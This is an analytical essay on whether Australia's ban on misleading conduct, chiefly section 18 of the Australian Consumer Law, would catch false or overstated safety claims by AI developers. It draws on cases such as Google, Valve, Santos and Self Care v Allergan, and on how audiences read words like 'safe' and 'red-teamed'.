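# Would Australia's ban on misleading conduct catch false safety claims by AI developers?

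## What the law forbids and what AI developers say about safety

The Australian Consumer Law (ACL), Schedule 2 to the Competition and Consumer Act 2010, applies in the same way to every industry and in every state and territory. One of its central rules is that a business must not mislead the people it deals with. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces the ACL with state and territory agencies, has used that rule against a phone maker, a hotel-comparison site and, more recently, companies that overstated how green their products were.

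Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also make claims about what they sell. They tell the public that a chatbot suits teenagers, that a model refuses most dangerous requests, or that they will stop work on a model that proves too risky. From here on, a safety claim means any statement a developer publishes about how safe its models, practices or plans are. Outsiders can rarely check these claims in full because the developer holds the model, the complete test results and the internal discussion of both. Some critics suspect developers of safety-washing, which means making a product or company appear safer, or more committed to safety, than it is.

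### The rule in section 18

Section 18 of the ACL bans conduct "in trade or commerce" that is "misleading or deceptive or is likely to mislead or deceive". Conduct is misleading or deceptive if it tends to lead people into error. Until 2011, almost the same wording was in section 52 of the Trade Practices Act 1974, and judges still rely on decisions about that section. A second subsection of section 18, reproduced in Australian Contract Law's *Australian Consumer Law*, stops the ACL's detailed rules on unfair practices from narrowing the general ban by implication. One of those rules, section 29, bans particular false statements about goods and services, such as statements about their quality, performance or benefits.

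Whoever brings a case under section 18 does not have to prove that the business meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone was misled. The High Court of Australia made both points in *Google Inc v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2013), a case about paid advertisements in search results. The ACCC had called no evidence that any user was misled, and the judges accepted that it did not have to. They added that a company could breach the ban even if it had acted reasonably and honestly.

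Much of the public dispute over AI safety claims is about whether companies believe what they publish about their own models. A court applying section 18 does not have to decide that question. A developer that ran its tests in good faith but drew the wrong conclusion may still breach the section by publishing that conclusion.

Some businesses think the rule is too harsh for AI. During the Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025), they pointed out that AI systems sometimes invent facts, and argued that liability without fault might discourage small firms from using them. The Treasury replied that banning misleading conduct regardless of intention is fundamental to consumer protection, and that businesses are responsible for making sure the technology they use is fit for its purpose. Its examples were mostly about information that consumers get from AI systems,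 such as a shop's chatbot that appears to compare prices everywhere but covers only the shop's own range, but the same rule governs what a company tells people about the AI system.

Silence can also count as conduct. According to the Australian Treasury, leaving something out may mislead where people could reasonably expect to be told about it. But a business need not volunteer every useful fact or disclose something it did not know. A developer that publishes nine reassuring test results and withholds an alarming tenth is therefore in a different position from one that never ran the tenth test. This difference could discourage developers from testing more.

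The ban does not cover everything that leaves people with a wrong idea. Merely causing confusion does not necessarily breach it. Google won its case because advertisers had written the misleading text and Google had displayed it without adopting or endorsing it. Developers will seldom be able to make that argument, since they write most of their safety claims themselves. It could apply when a developer passes on an outside tester's findings, depending on whether readers would think the developer was vouching for them.

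A court takes four steps to decide whether someone has breached section 18. It identifies the conduct precisely, asks whether it took place in trade or commerce, works out what meaning it conveyed, and decides whether, given that meaning, it was misleading or likely to mislead. The High Court of Australia restated these steps in 2023.

A case about phones shows how the steps apply. In its guidance for businesses, the ACCC describes nine advertisements in which Samsung showed people using Galaxy phones in swimming pools and the sea. Publishing the advertisements was the conduct, and selling phones is plainly trade. One advertisement invited buyers to capture their Sunday surf session. The slogan did not use the word "waterproof", but it conveyed that the phone could go in the surf. In fact, pool and sea water could corrode the charging port. Samsung admitted that it had misrepresented the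 phones' water resistance, and in June 2022 the Federal Court ordered it to pay A$14 million.

The third and fourth steps are likely to be much harder for a safety claim about an AI model. Everyone agrees what a corroded port is, but people who call a model "safe" may mean that it will not upset a child, that it will not help somebody build a weapon, or that it will not act against its developer's instructions.

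### Six kinds of safety claim

Developers make claims of all these sorts, in places ranging from app announcements to technical reports of a hundred pages or more. The claims fall into six kinds when sorted by form: how definite the statement is, what it compares, and whether it concerns the present or the future. Sorting them by subject (children, weapons, loss of control) would be less useful because it would show little about how a court would treat them.

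*Product marketing* is the most familiar kind of safety claim. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced new settings for families who use ChatGPT, along with "notifications to keep teens safe". ConnectSafely's *AI for youth shouldn't just be powerful, it must be safe*, a text written in OpenAI's voice, says more broadly that the company focuses on making AI that is "safe, age-appropriate, and trustworthy by default". These statements address parents deciding whether to let a child use a product, as a toy's label does. The ACCC already has a category for them, the "premium claim", which includes suggestions that a product is safer than others. It gives "non-toxic" as an example and tells businesses that they must be able to prove such claims.

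Developers often publish the qualifications to a marketing claim separately. When OpenAI later released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections on by default, it acknowledged that the safeguards could not guarantee that every response would be appropriate, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. A parent who had read only "safe by default" would miss that qualification.

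*Figures from tests* can mislead even though they are exact and technical and look nothing like marketing. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that screen what users type and what the model answers. The company reported that the filters cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to trick a model into giving help it should refuse) from 86% to 4.4%. A figure like this can be wrong if somebody miscounted. Even if it is correct, it can mislead readers who take it for the rate at which determined attackers would succeed in real life, because it describes one collection of prompts on one version of one model.

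Many such figures appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer may also give an *overall risk rating*, a single verdict drawn from many results, in the system card or a separate risk report. In 2025 Amazon evaluated its Nova Premier model and concluded that it was "safe for public release". "Safe" meant that the model had stayed under the thresholds Amazon set in its tests for three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; and the automation of AI research. Other developers use a grade such as "low" or "medium". Both kinds of rating are expert judgements, and two competent teams might reach different ones from the same results.

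*Comparisons* measure a model against something else, usually the developer's own earlier models. In May 2025 Google described Gemini 2.5 as "our most secure model family to date". "Our safest model" is the same kind of claim. Such a claim may be true of a model that is still easy to attack, because it sets no absolute standard. But it implies that somebody measured both models fairly. The ACCC warns businesses that a comparison can mislead if it is inaccurate or does not compare the products fairly. A developer that changed its tests between two models, or reported only the tests on which the newer one improved, might be making a misleading comparison.

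*Commitments in safety frameworks* concern future conduct. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta committed to stop developing a model if it found that the model would uniquely enable certain catastrophic outcomes and that Meta could not reduce the risk enough. Nobody can judge such a commitment true or false when it is published, but under the ACL a statement about a future matter counts as misleading if whoever made it lacked reasonable grounds for it.

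The last category is *mission statements*, in which a company explains why it exists. The start-up Safe Superintelligence, which had no product to sell at the time, announced itself in June 2024 with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Because such statements are broad and hopeful, a company might defend them as puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable person would take it as fact. The ACCC's example is a restaurant that claims to have the "best steaks on earth". The comparison is imperfect because diners know that restaurants talk like that, whereas an investor or a job applicant may well take a company's stated devotion to safety seriously, and the company may hope they do.

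One launch announcement can contain several of these kinds of statement, such as a slogan, a comparison, a percentage and a link to a system card. This report sorts statements into six kinds, but a court would read each statement together with the words around it.

### Safety-washing and AI-washing

The word "safety-washing" spread in 2022 through LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites used by people concerned about the risks of advanced AI. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, proposed it as a counterpart to greenwashing, which means making a product or company appear better for the environment than it is. His example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. By his account, Chevron spent little on maintaining the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl expected something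 similar in AI. As safety research attracted more money and attention, more people would have reason to present their projects as safer than they were. He pointed to a new company that planned to train models to operate other software and described this plan as the "safest path to general intelligence". The word may be older, since one reader replied that people working on AI ethics were already using it in 2018.

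Forum writers use the term loosely, and much of what they complain about would be hard to bring under section 18. Examples include a company that picks whichever idea of safety is easiest to satisfy, or one that sets up a safety team, shows it off to journalists and gives it no power. Choosing a convenient research agenda does not by itself mislead anyone. A case would need to show that the company conveyed something about the agenda or the team that was wrong. Some forum users think the term implies bad faith and want a separate one for people who overstate their safety work by accident, but section 18 is wider in this respect, because accidental overstatement can also breach it.

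A similar term, AI-washing, has caught on faster among regulators and law firms, and the two are easy to confuse. The ACCC's *Recent developments in artificial intelligence* (2025) uses it for misleading or overstated claims about what an AI system can do. *AI-washing and cyber-washing*, a briefing by the Australian law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, also includes claims about how much AI a business uses, such as a service sold as AI-powered when people do the work, or a "chatbot" that only matches keywords.

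The best-known cases are American. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled charges against two investment advisers (Taylor, Nolan and Henningsen 2026, *Contentious AI*). One, Delphia, had advertised an AI system for spotting promising companies but had never built it. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, took action against DoNotPay, which had promoted its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", and in February 2025 announced an order requiring it to stop making that claim.

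Businesses AI-wash when they exaggerate what their technology can do, and safety-wash when they play down what could go wrong with it. The evidence needed would also differ. The case against Delphia could rest on the fact that its system did not exist. A developer accused of safety-washing will usually have a real model that does everything advertised, so the dispute will be about how often and how badly it fails, and what the developer knew about this when it published the claim. Some claims do both. Taylor and colleagues note the ACCC's concern about companies that wrongly promote AI systems as able to work with little human supervision. Such a claim exaggerates the system's ability, and a customer could reasonably take it to mean that the system is safe to leave alone.

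Australian enforcement has so far focused on familiar consumer problems. In October 2025, the ACCC sued Microsoft over how it sold Microsoft 365 subscriptions after adding its AI assistant, Copilot. The ACCC alleged that Microsoft had told about 2.7 million customers to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel, without mentioning a cheaper plan that excluded it. The case did not concern Copilot's safety. Corrs Chambers Westgarth found no guidance from Australian regulators on advertising claims about AI and suggested that businesses apply the ACCC's guidance on environmental claims instead.

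The ACL does not use the term "safety-washing", and a court would not need it. The court would apply the four steps to the particular statement, whichever of the six kinds it was: a slogan for parents, a jailbreak figure, a judgement that a model is safe to release, a comparison with last year's model, a promise to stop, or a statement of purpose.

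## Whether a safety statement is covered by the law at all

Before a court considers what a safety claim means, it must be satisfied that the ACL applies. That depends on the setting in which the developer made the claim, whether Australian law reaches the company, and which provision fits. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth has not yet seen a substantive Australian case centred on AI, so the answers have to come from disputes about a building site, an online game store and a gas producer.

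### Statements made in trade or commerce

The leading decision on the words "in trade or commerce" arose from a workplace accident. Australian Contract Law's *Concrete Constructions v Nelson* recounts that a foreman gave a worker named Nelson false information about how the air-conditioning shafts on a building site were fixed. Nelson fell down one of the shafts and sued his employer, arguing among other things that it had misled him in trade or commerce.

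When the case reached the High Court in 1990, the judges considered two readings of the words. The wider reading covered anything a company did in running its business, while the narrower one required the conduct itself to be part of an activity or transaction that is commercial by nature. Four of the seven judges chose the narrower reading. In their view, the section was about how a company behaves towards people, "be they consumers or not", with whom it has or may have commercial dealings. One employee telling another about the construction work did not qualify. A case note on the decision, *Concrete Constructions (N.S.W.) Pty Ltd v. Nelson*, says that litigants had spent a decade using the provision in disputes over takeovers and industrial relations, and that the court took the opportunity to narrow it.

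Two of the other judges, Justices Brennan and McHugh, would have limited the section to protecting people as consumers. Justice Brennan would have read "trade or commerce" widely, because he thought no "scalpel of principle" could separate a statement from the commercial activity around it. If the consumer limit had prevailed, a developer might have answered complaints about its technical reports by pointing out that hardly any consumers read them. The majority's test also protects investors and business partners.

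A product page is clearly covered, since advertising a subscription is commercial. An announcement of parental controls is also covered, even if the controls are free, because it promotes a product that the company wants families to use.

It is harder to show that the law covers a system card, because the developer could say that the card is a technical report, written for researchers and merely incidental to selling the model. But the developer publishes the card with the model, and a business customer may well read it to decide whether to build on the model. The nearest comparison is the Federal Court of Australia's *Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility v Santos Limited* (2026), in which a shareholder group sued a gas producer over an investor presentation, an annual report and a climate change report. None of these was an advertisement for gas, yet both sides agreed that Santos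 had made the statements in trade or commerce. That agreement does not bind anyone else, but Santos contested many other points and won the case, so its lawyers presumably saw little to gain from disputing this one. The law therefore probably covers a system card for a model on sale, but it is much less certain to cover a report on an experimental model that the company never intends to offer to anyone.

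The narrow reading could matter most for research papers. The wider reading would have covered what a developer's scientists publish, because they do their research in the course of its business. Under the majority's test, a paper written for other scientists probably falls outside section 18, even if its conclusions are wrong. That changes once the company uses the result to sell something. Section 18 might not cover Anthropic's figure of 4.4% for successful jailbreaks in a conference paper, but might cover the same figure on a page for business customers, because the second publication is separate conduct. Developers often announce research and products on the same website, so a court may have trouble telling them apart.

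Whether the law covers a chief executive's interview or social media post depends on its subject and audience. A launch-day post calling a new model "our safest yet" is advertising. An hour-long conversation about whether AI will endanger humanity in twenty years is mostly opinion on a public question, but a sentence in it telling listeners that the company's own chatbot is safe for their children could still be commercial. Justice Toohey said that the conduct must be in trade or commerce, and that a mere connection with it is not enough. Internal messages are the most clearly excluded, because they closely resemble what the foreman said to Nelson. An employee's note telling a colleague that a model is ready for release is not covered, though a court might later read it as evidence of what the company knew.

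The ban is hard to apply to evidence given to a parliamentary committee for two reasons. First, a witness who answers senators' questions is not dealing with customers, and the company's commercial interest in friendly regulation does not obviously make the testimony a commercial activity. The second and larger obstacle is parliamentary privilege. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, evidence to a federal committee is part of Parliament's proceedings, and nobody may use it in court to challenge its truth or the witness's good faith. Parliament can punish a witness's knowingly misleading evidence as contempt. If the company repeats the same assurance in a press release or a sales document, privilege does not automatically protect the repeated statement, and a court can examine the new publication in the ordinary way.

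### Companies based abroad

Many frontier developers are headquartered in the United States and publish most of their safety claims to a worldwide audience. The main authority on whether the ACL reaches such a company is the Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Valve Corporation v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2017). Valve runs Steam, an online store for computer games, from Washington State. It had about 2.2 million Australian accounts but no Australian office or staff, and it took payment in US dollars. Its customer agreement said that fees were not refundable. The ACCC sued because the ACL gives buyers of faulty goods a right to a refund in some circumstances.

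The ACCC could succeed by showing either that Valve had made the statements in Australia or that it carried on business there, in which case the ACL also applied to its conduct elsewhere.

Valve argued that it had acted only in Washington State, where it uploaded its web pages, and that customers had come to it. The judges asked where, in substance, Valve had made the statements. They reasoned that an overseas company that has a relationship with Australian customers and addresses statements to them is likely to be making those statements in Australia, where the customers open and read them, even if people in other countries can read the same page. The judges found some support in defamation law, under which an article on the internet ordinarily does its damage where somebody downloads it.

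Valve's customers had to accept the agreement before they could buy a game, whereas users don't have to accept a safety page. But the court reached the same conclusion about Valve's separate refund policy, because Valve had many Australian subscribers and the policy was in effect addressed to them. A page assuring ChatGPT subscribers that the product is safe seems similar when a subscriber in Perth reads it. This reasoning applies less clearly to a technical report addressed to nobody in particular.

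For that kind of document, the second route is more useful. Section 5 of the Competition and Consumer Act extends the ACL to conduct outside Australia by a company "carrying on business within Australia". The trial judge had given six reasons for finding that Valve did so:

- It had millions of Australian accounts and earned continuing revenue from them.
- Three of its servers in Australia stored games temporarily when customers asked for them.
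- It owned equipment in the country that had cost about US$1.2 million.
- It paid tens of thousands of dollars a month for rack space and power.
- It relied on Australian network companies to deliver its games faster.
- It had contracts with international delivery companies, at least one of which it knew to have servers in Australia.

The appeal judges agreed with the trial judge on this point, although they did not need to decide it because they had already found that Valve made the statements in Australia. Valve had relied on an earlier decision about an overseas website that signed up more than 2,000 Australians, where the judge looked for physical activity in Australia "through human instrumentalities". The Federal Court of Australia declined to treat that as a fixed requirement. It looked for acts within the country that made up or supported the company's transactions, and did not require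 an office. The business also does not have to seek a profit, so a non-profit laboratory is not exempt on that ground.

The ACCC's media release *Full Federal Court confirms that Valve misled gamers* stated more flatly than the judges had that Valve carried on business in Australia and was therefore bound by the ACL. MinterEllison's *Full steam ahead* reports that the High Court later refused to hear a further appeal.

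A developer with paying Australian users and a local office or servers would be very unlikely to escape the law by arguing that it does not carry on business in Australia. That argument would be stronger for a developer that serves Australians entirely from overseas data centres, though the ACCC could still rely on statements addressed to its Australian customers. It is most doubtful that the law would cover a company that posts a free model online for anyone to download and has no Australian accounts, staff or equipment. Google is much easier to reach because it has an Australian company as well as an American one. Cornwalls' *Location, location, location* describes a 2021 ruling that Google LLC and Google Australia had both misled some Android users about the collection of location data.

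### Five provisions that could apply

Section 18 is the broadest provision that might catch a safety claim. Its text, reproduced in Australian Competition Law's *Misleading or deceptive conduct*, does not mention consumers, goods or services. Section 29, whose opening words appear in Australian Contract Law's *False or misleading representations about goods or services*, also requires the company to have made the statement in connection with supplying or promoting goods or services. The ACCC often relies on both sections, partly because a breach of section 29 can lead to a financial penalty.

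| Provision | What it bans | Link required | How strict the test is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL, section 18 | Misleading or deceptive conduct in general | Trade or commerce | A real chance that the conduct will mislead is enough |
| ACL, section 29 | False or misleading statements on listed subjects, such as quality, performance or benefits | Trade or commerce, and the supply or promotion of goods or services | The statement must be false or misleading and concern a listed subject |
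| ACL, section 33 | Conduct liable to mislead the public about the nature, manufacturing process, characteristics, suitability or quantity of goods | Trade or commerce, and goods | There must be an actual probability that the public would be misled |
| ACL, section 34 | Conduct liable to mislead the public about the nature, characteristics, suitability or quantity of services | Trade or commerce, and services | The same phrase, "liable to mislead", so presumably the same test as section 33 |
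| Corporations Act 2001, section 1041H | Misleading or deceptive conduct in Australia | A financial product or service, such as shares | Much the same as section 18 |

Section 33 is narrower than section 18 because it requires an actual probability that the public would be misled. Section 18 requires only a real or "not remote" chance of misleading somebody, as the Federal Court of Australia explained in the Santos case. Suppose a developer describes a model as "tested for child safety" when it has tested only the English version. If a court thought that readers might well take the phrase to cover every language, but was not persuaded that they probably would, the claim could breach section 18 but not section 33.

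In the Santos case, the shareholder group used section 33 to challenge what Santos had said about its products, natural gas and hydrogen, and section 18 and section 1041H to challenge its emissions targets. Claims about AI could be divided the same way. A claim that a model refuses to help with weapons is about a product and could come under any of the first four provisions in the table, depending on whether the model is a good or a service. A promise to stop training a dangerous model is about how the company will behave, and may not involve any customer or product when the company makes it, so section 18 is the natural fit.

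Section 1041H protects investors, and it can cover a company's statement even if the statement doesn't mention the company's shares. Money Management's *ASIC wins key appeal* describes a case that the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the companies regulator, brought against a former director of Citrofresh, a listed company. Citrofresh had made an announcement about its products to the Australian stock exchange. The trial judge held that the announcement did not concern a financial product because it did not refer to one, but the appeal judges said this was a mistake. So an Australian-listed software company that assures the stock exchange that its AI is safe may be making a statement about its shares. An article on Mondaq says the section can also apply to directors and officers personally. The section is less clearly useful against an American developer whose shares trade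 only in New York, because it is limited to conduct "in this jurisdiction".

### Whether a model is a good or a service

Section 33 applies to goods and section 34 to services, but AI models do not fit neatly into either category. The Australian Treasury examined this problem in its October 2025 review, after a public consultation that began a year earlier. It found that the ACL's protections were generally well suited to AI, but that uncertainty over what counts as a good or a service was a barrier to applying them.

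The ACL's definition of goods includes computer software, and the Treasury thought AI was likely to count as software. Services include performing work and granting rights or access in return for payment. The categories are mutually exclusive, so when a company supplies both together, the transaction as a whole must be classed as one or the other. For example, the Treasury thought a security camera that stores its footage online would most likely be a good, even though the storage alone is a service.

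The Federal Court of Australia's trial decision against Valve, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Valve Corporation (No 3)* (2016), considered whether licensing software to a customer amounts to supplying goods. According to the Australian Treasury, it confirmed that software delivered over the internet is a good, but left open the possibility that data bundled with it is not, if a computer cannot execute the data. This distinction is hard to apply to AI. A model that people can download consists mainly of weights, which are very large files of numbers that a separate program uses in its calculations. A court could regard the weights as an essential part of the software or as data. A chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers looks more like a service, since the customer receives answers and never possesses the model. A phone app connected to that chatbot combines downloaded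 software with a service.

Some people consulted wanted a third category for digital products, similar to "digital content" in British law. The Australian Treasury saw no evidence that the existing law was failing badly enough to justify this, and worried that mixed products would become even harder to classify. It preferred to add digital products to the definition of goods and publish better guidance.

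Uncertainty about whether an AI model is a good or a service will seldom defeat a complaint about a safety claim. Section 18 applies either way, and section 29 covers both goods and services. A claimant can also plead sections 33 and 34 as alternatives. The catchwords of the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Google LLC (No 2)* (2021) indicate that the ACCC did this over the location settings on Android phones. The court settled on section 34, which covers services. The distinction could still matter for claims about training, because section 33 refers to the manufacturing process and section 34 does not. A false account of how a developer trained its model might fit section 33 well, but if the model turned out to be a service, the account would have to count as a statement about the service's nature or characteristics, which might be harder to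 show.

The classification as a good or a service matters more once somebody is hurt. Manufacturers are liable for safety defects in goods, which exist when the goods are less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. Courts may consider how the manufacturer marketed the goods. If a downloadable model is a good, a confident safety claim could raise the standard it has to meet. The ACL also guarantees consumers that goods will match their description and meet any extra promises about their performance. The guarantees that the Australian Treasury lists for services instead cover care and skill, fitness for purpose and timely delivery. Some submissions asked the government to make mandatory safety standards for AI products, but most did not support this, and the review found no evidence yet that would justify it.

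### Developers and the businesses that use their models

Corrs Chambers Westgarth thinks consumer law and similar rules will typically apply to deployers, the businesses that build AI into their own products and services, rather than to the AI's developers. It reasons that developers can use their contracts to exclude liability for what happens when people use their systems.

In one common situation, a shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a warranty has expired. The shop has then misled its customer, whoever trained the model. The developer may still have to pay. In an example from the Australian Treasury, a small business rents a chatbot from a large supplier for $1,000 a month, and the chatbot misleads the business's customers. The business is liable to them, but the price is low enough for the business to count as a consumer itself, so it could recover money from the supplier if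 the fault made the chatbot unfit for its purpose.

Safety claims are different because the developer makes them itself. If a developer publishes a page stating that its model is safe for teenagers, the page is the developer's own conduct under section 18, even if other companies have built products on the same model. Google was in this position when it lost the case about location data. Clayton Utz's *Google judgment* traces the breaches of sections 18, 29 and 34 to what Google itself had told users on their screens. Many developers also sell chatbots directly to the public, which makes them deployers too.

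Exclusion clauses would not help a developer much either. A contract can settle which of its parties bears a loss, but the ACCC is not a party. Valve lost to the ACCC even though its customer agreement placed the entire risk of using Steam on the customer, disclaimed all warranties, chose the law of Washington State and sent disputes to the courts there. The disclaimers made things worse, since one of the statements that the Federal Court of Australia found misleading was that Valve had excluded its customers' statutory guarantees.

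Deployers run their own risk when they repeat a developer's assurances. A company that sells homework software to schools and advertises it as "built on the safest AI model" has made a safety claim, and will probably have no test results of its own to support it. Whether it is liable alongside the developer would depend, as in Google's 2013 case, on whether teachers would reasonably think it was vouching for the claim.

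## What a safety claim conveys, and to whom

A court must work out what a statement conveyed before it can decide whether the statement was misleading. People can understand the same words differently, so the court must also decide whose reading counts. The High Court of Australia explained how to do both in Self Care v Allergan (2023), a dispute about wrinkle cream.

### How a court finds the meaning

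Self Care sold a cream called Inhibox in a box labelled "instant Botox® alternative". Allergan, which owns the Botox brand, sued. One Botox treatment smooths wrinkles for up to four months, but Inhibox's effect was noticeable for eight hours at most. Allergan argued that Self Care's label amounted to a promise that the results would last as long as an injection's, and an appeal court agreed. By the time the case reached the High Court, Self Care accepted that such a promise would have been misleading but argued that it had never made one. The High Court ruled in its favour.

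The judges read the label together with everything printed around it. On the back of the box, Self Care had written that the effect "lasts for hours", which contradicted the promise Allergan alleged. The words "long term" also appeared there, but the judges thought buyers would take them to mean they could keep applying the cream. The judges also considered that people bought Inhibox from a pharmacy and applied it at home, while Botox required a health professional with a needle and was likely to cost more. A reasonable buyer would have thought a cream that worked instantly and lasted as long as an injection was too good to be true.

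A court would read a developer's web page the same way. If "safe for teens" appears above a paragraph about blocking sexual content, readers may take it to mean only that the model blocks sexual content. If the phrase appears alone in an app store, no context limits it to that meaning.

When a company addresses the public, the court reads its words as an ordinary and reasonable member of the intended audience would. The court decides what this hypothetical person knows. It excludes from the audience the very ignorant and the very knowledgeable, the habitually cautious and the exceptionally careless, and anyone whose assumptions are extreme or fanciful. The remaining members may still react to the same words in several reasonable ways.

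In the Botox case, the appeal court reasoned that the market would have included some people who knew that Botox lasts about four months. The High Court of Australia said this was wrong, because any real audience contains people with different levels of knowledge, and the question is what knowledge to attribute to the imaginary audience. A developer therefore gains little by showing that some parents had read its system card, and a claimant gains little by finding a parent who believed the chatbot was conscious.

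A claimant has to show only a real chance that a safety claim would mislead people, not that it would mislead most of them. Three Federal Court judges, Wigney, O'Bryan and Jackson (2020), in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v TPG Internet Pty Ltd*, doubted an older test that required a "not insignificant number" of people to be at risk, because imaginary readers can almost never be meaningfully counted. Suppose a developer produces a survey in which nine out of ten parents understood its claim correctly. The survey might help to show that the tenth parent's reading was unreasonable, but if that reading was also reasonable, the developer could still lose.

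The ACCC lost that case, however, because "prepayment" did not imply what it alleged. TPG, an internet provider, required new customers to pay a "prepayment" of A$20 for extra usage. It topped up the balance whenever it fell below A$10 and kept whatever remained when the customer left, so almost everybody forfeited at least A$10. The ACCC argued that "prepayment" implied that customers could use all of the money or get it back. Justice Wigney and his colleagues compared the word to "deposit", which means that people must pay something now but doesn't specify what happens to it later. Customers who wanted to know could find the answer by reading further.

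### What "clean" and "zero emissions" meant to investors

The case against Santos shows how a company can defeat a claim of misleading conduct solely because of what its statements are found to mean. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility, a non-profit shareholder group, challenged three documents that Santos published in December 2020 and February 2021. It asked the Federal Court of Australia for declarations and an injunction, but not damages. In February 2026, Justice Markovic dismissed the whole case, including the part about Santos's emissions targets, and ordered the group to pay Santos's costs.

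Both sides accepted that Santos had been addressing current and future investors, financial institutions and corporate advisers, but they disagreed about what these people knew. The shareholder group pointed out that about 80% of shareholders held fewer than 5,000 shares each, and said such shareholders could not be expected to know how companies make hydrogen. Santos described a narrower audience that was interested enough in climate policy to seek out the documents and knew that twenty-year plans change.

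The judge settled on investors somewhere in between, who cared about climate change to varying degrees and had no scientific training. They knew that the world was moving towards cleaner energy, but not precisely which technologies it would use. They expected Santos's plans to change, and had read at least one of the three documents. Santos had opened its investor day with its net-zero target and put the target on the cover of its annual report, so it was hard to argue that it was addressing only well-informed investors. A developer that puts safety at the top of a launch announcement would have the same difficulty if it later said that the announcement was meant only for researchers.

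The annual report described Santos as a supplier of natural gas "providing clean energy". The shareholder group argued that readers would take this to mean that burning gas adds little to global warming, and it cited a dictionary that defined "clean fuel" as fuel producing minimal greenhouse gas emissions. The judge thought readers would understand "clean" to mean cleaner than coal and diesel. In the same report, Santos had written about customers switching from those fuels to "cleaner fuels such as natural gas", and had listed a target for reducing its customers' emissions. Ordinary people also know that burning gas gives off greenhouse gases. The judge took the phrase "clean fuels company" as a description of what Santos hoped to become.

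The shareholder group also had an email from a Santos director who had read a draft of the climate report and asked whether "clean" meant "totally CO2 emission free". The judge gave it little weight because the draft was not in evidence and the director had raised only one possible interpretation. A court would probably give similarly little weight to an AI developer's leaked messages as evidence of what a safety claim means, unless the messages discuss the wording the company published.

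The group had a stronger argument about hydrogen. Santos planned to make hydrogen from natural gas and store the resulting carbon dioxide underground, and called the product "zero-emissions hydrogen". Experts from both sides agreed that the process captures most or nearly all of the carbon dioxide, but some escapes. The group said that readers without scientific training would take "zero" literally. The judge held that they would understand it as no *net* emissions, with carbon credits offsetting whatever escaped. Santos had used "clean" and "zero-emissions" interchangeably, had called the same hydrogen "carbon neutral", and had mentioned offsets in its climate reports since 2018.

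The judge also found, on mixed evidence, that the phrase had no settled meaning in the Australian energy industry at the time. Santos's expert admitted that he could not name a publication that called hydrogen made from gas "zero emissions", and in 2021 he had co-written an article with a footnote calling it "low emissions, not zero emissions". But the shareholder group's expert had observed in a co-written paper that many governments treated the two terms as equivalent.

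This is the most debatable of the judge's findings about words. An investor with no scientific training probably would not know that an industry used "zero" loosely. The better reason for the result is that Santos had explained the term in its own publications, although the judge accepted that some investors would have read only one of them. German courts are stricter about ambiguous environmental terms in advertising. The group had challenged both phrases under section 33, but it might also have lost under the lower threshold in section 18, because the judge found that a reasonable reader would not have understood the words as the group alleged.

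### Four words and four audiences

Developers use several terms whose meanings are at least as unsettled as that of "zero-emissions hydrogen". Researchers call a model "aligned" if it pursues the goals its makers intended. A model has been "red-teamed" if its developer has had people try to make it misbehave. No Australian court seems to have interpreted "aligned", "red-teamed", "safe" or "low risk" in a claim about AI, so the readings in this table are predictions.

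| Claim | Parent | Business buyer | Investor | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | It will not harm or upset my child | It will not leak our data or insult our customers | There is no known problem likely to cost the company a great deal | It passed certain tests, which I should look up |
| "Aligned" | Little, or perhaps that it is well behaved | It follows our instructions | The company can control what it sells | The developer trained it towards certain goals, with unknown success |
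| "Low risk" | There is nothing to worry about | Serious failures will be rare in our work | An expensive accident is unlikely | It scored "low" on the developer's own scale for named dangers |
| "Red-teamed" | Experts checked it and it passed | Experts attacked it and the developer fixed what they found | The company takes testing seriously | People attacked it, for a period and with results that I need to know |

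Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the results are well below the developer's limits. Nobody has tested how the model talks to distressed teenagers. The developer then publishes the sentence "Our testing shows that the model is low risk" in four places.

On a page for families, the sentence is probably misleading. A parent deciding whether to let a fourteen-year-old use the product would assume it applies to fourteen-year-olds, but the developer has no test results for that age group. In a technical report, the same sentence follows a definition of "low" and a list of the dangers tested, so a specialist would understand it correctly.

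The other two audiences are harder to predict. An investor like the ones in the Santos case would have no technical training, but would know that a young industry is uncertain. They might take "low risk" to mean that the company knew of no serious problem, and they would be wrong if it had just received a hundred complaints from parents. Business buyers would differ. A bank with its own security team would probably ask what the developer had tested, while a tutoring company with three employees might read the sentence much as a parent would.

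Expertise can make a reader easier to mislead. A specialist may take "red-teamed by external experts" to mean weeks of work with good access to the model. If the testers had one afternoon and a public version of the chatbot, the claim has given the specialist a false impression that most parents would not have formed.

A developer defending "red-teamed" could rely on the reasoning about "prepayment". The term means that people attacked the model, but it doesn't specify what they found, just as "deposit" doesn't specify whether the money is refundable. That argument seems sound when the term appears in a bare list of the steps taken before a release. It is weaker when "red-teamed" appears on a sales page between "secure" and "trusted by hospitals", because those phrases suggest that the results were good.

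"Aligned" and "safe" are vague in different ways. In Miller v BMW, a 2010 case about an insurance loan, two judges of the High Court of Australia distinguished documents too uncertain to convey any particular meaning from documents with more than one meaning, which may mislead at least some people if one of those meanings is misleading. A parent who sees "aligned" for the first time may form no definite belief, so a court would have little to find false. "Safe" suggests several definite meanings, and a developer with evidence for only one of them risks misleading people who understand the word in another sense.

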